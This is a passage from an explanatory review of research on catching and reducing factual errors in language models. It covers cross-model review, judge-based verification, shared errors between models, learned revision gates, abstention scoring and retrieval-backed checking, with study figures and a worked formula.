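Using a second model helped more. One fresh review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, while two fresh reviews by Claude found 42.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may be a better reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better than Claude. None of the tasks was a closed-book question. Song also excluded one set of Claude's reviews because it might not have been unedited model output, and could not verify the others.

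*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 models on nine tasks, including factual questions. It measured the gain from using a judge as the percentage of right answers among those the judge accepts minus the percentage of right answers overall. If 60% of all answers are right and 75% of the accepted ones are, the gain is 15 percentage points.

Models gained least when they judged their own answers, even though they did so in a separate request. They gained most when they judged answers from a different model family (Llama rather than Qwen, for example). The more a judge's own solutions resembled those it was judging, the more wrong answers it accepted. Some of the advantage of judging a different family may come from which models were paired, because a strong model makes few errors and so has more to catch in a weaker model's answers than in its own.

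Gains were smaller on tasks that depend on knowledge than on mathematics and logic puzzles, because checking a fact takes much the same knowledge as supplying it. A second model can therefore help if it has knowledge the first lacks, but checking is no easier for it.

Pairing models whose errors overlap less may barely reduce the share of false claims that both accept. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of models judge the same claims and used a simple classifier to read each verdict from the model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both accepted fell only slightly, from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another kind of classifier it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

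Their formula explains why. If the two models accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then:

share accepted by both = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Making two critics more accurate can help more than making their errors less correlated. Suppose each critic accepts 20% of false claims. If their errors were unrelated, both would accept the same false claim 4% of the time. With a correlation of 0.36, that rises to 0.04 + 0.36 × 0.16 ≈ 9.8%. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers it to 8.2%, while using slightly better critics that each accept 15% lowers it to 6.8%, even with the correlation still at 0.36.

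Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that needs no answer key: asking a model about both a claim and its opposite. For example, a model that agrees both that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72 must be wrong once. When the researchers used the models' written verdicts, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and the researchers could prove from contradictions alone that at least 11% were. The check misses errors when a model consistently accepts a false claim and rejects its opposite.

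### Revising only some answers

These methods are meant to improve the critic. Zhang tested a learned rule, called a gate, that leaves the critic unchanged and uses the first answer to determine whether to request a revision. The table shows percentage accuracy in four of Zhang's tests.

| Model and task | Every first answer kept | Every answer revised | Gate decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, BoolQ | 80.8 | 72.3 | 86.0 |
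| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4 | 43.0 | 43.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 66.6 | 77.8 | 71.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, Corr2Cause | 56.1 | 83.7 | 56.1 |

With Qwen2.5-7B, the gate turned a loss of 8.5 points into a gain of 5.2. With Llama, nearly all of the gain came from revision itself, and the gate added 0.6 points. With Qwen3-Coder, the gate prevented a gain of 27.6 points, though that gain is doubtful.

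Zhang calls these results exploratory because he could not match every score to the settings that produced it, or confirm in every case that the gate had been tuned without the test questions. The BoolQ questions also came with their passages, so the tests were not closed-book, and training the gate still requires an answer key.

### Withholding doubtful answers

A model that can't correct an answer may still be able to withhold it. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, used a scoring rule that favors withholding uncertain answers. If the user wants at least 85% confidence, a right answer earns 0.15 points, a wrong one loses 0.85, and "I don't know" scores zero. Answering then has a better expected score than "I don't know" only when the chance of being right is above 85%.

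One experiment tested Qwen3-14B on 2,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, without search, and compared two ways of deciding which answers to show. The simpler method was to ask the model whether its proposed answer was true and use the probability of "True" as its confidence, adjusted to match how often the model was right. The other method used a copy of the model fine-tuned on 8,000 question-and-answer pairs marked right or wrong.

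Averaged over two confidence levels, the trained selector raised the share of questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the error rate among those answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. Per 1,000 questions, that is about 264 right answers instead of 156, with about 45 wrong answers either way. The selector still withheld more than two-thirds of the answers.

It did not transfer well to NQ-Open, a set of questions that people had typed into Google. It beat the simpler method there but scored below zero, so saying "I don't know" every time would have scored higher. Using reinforcement learning to teach the model itself when to abstain brought no consistent gains.

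The choice of confidence signal also matters. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared signals while withholding the same number of answers each time. On average, 59% of the withheld answers were wrong when the signal was the probability of the answer's words, compared with 85% for semantic entropy, which measures how much several sampled answers differ in meaning. A model trained to abstain did about as well as semantic entropy, at 84%.

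Resampling can therefore help a model decide when not to answer, even if voting does not improve its answers. But it can't expose an error that the model repeats every time. If every sample gives 1883 for the lamp, the model looks certain even if that date is wrong. In a later version of *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues warn against treating agreement as proof and suggest using it to flag questions that need further checking, for example by looking up evidence.

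### Looking the answer up

If the model searches for the lamp's patent and finds a record dated 1881, the question is no longer closed-book. The record gives the model a fact it lacked and serves as external feedback, as a program's output does in code repair. But a search does not return a pass or a fail. The model still has to find the right document, read it correctly and rely on it rather than on its memory, and the document may be wrong.

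Tie and colleagues ran Reflexion with and without outside tools and averaged the results over several models. On HotpotQA, the models' first answers were right 80.8% of the time. Reflexion without tools lowered this to 69.5%, and Reflexion with tools raised it to 88.0%. On CommonSenseQA, accuracy fell from 80.0% to 63.9% without tools and rose to 82.2% with them.

The contrast probably overstates the value of looking things up, because Reflexion was designed to receive outside feedback and works unusually badly without it. On HotpotQA, Self-Refine reached 85.5% without tools, the same score as RARR, which searches for evidence and edits the answer to match it.

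A model can also combine search with Chain-of-Verification, in which it checks each fact with a separate question. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) combines them because a model using Chain-of-Verification alone may rely on its own memory and confirm wrong answers.

Looking things up matters most for obscure facts. In the biography test by Dhuliawala and colleagues, 71.4% of Llama's facts were supported when it checked its own draft from memory, compared with 61.6% for the search-based service PerplexityAI. But PerplexityAI did better on the rarest facts.
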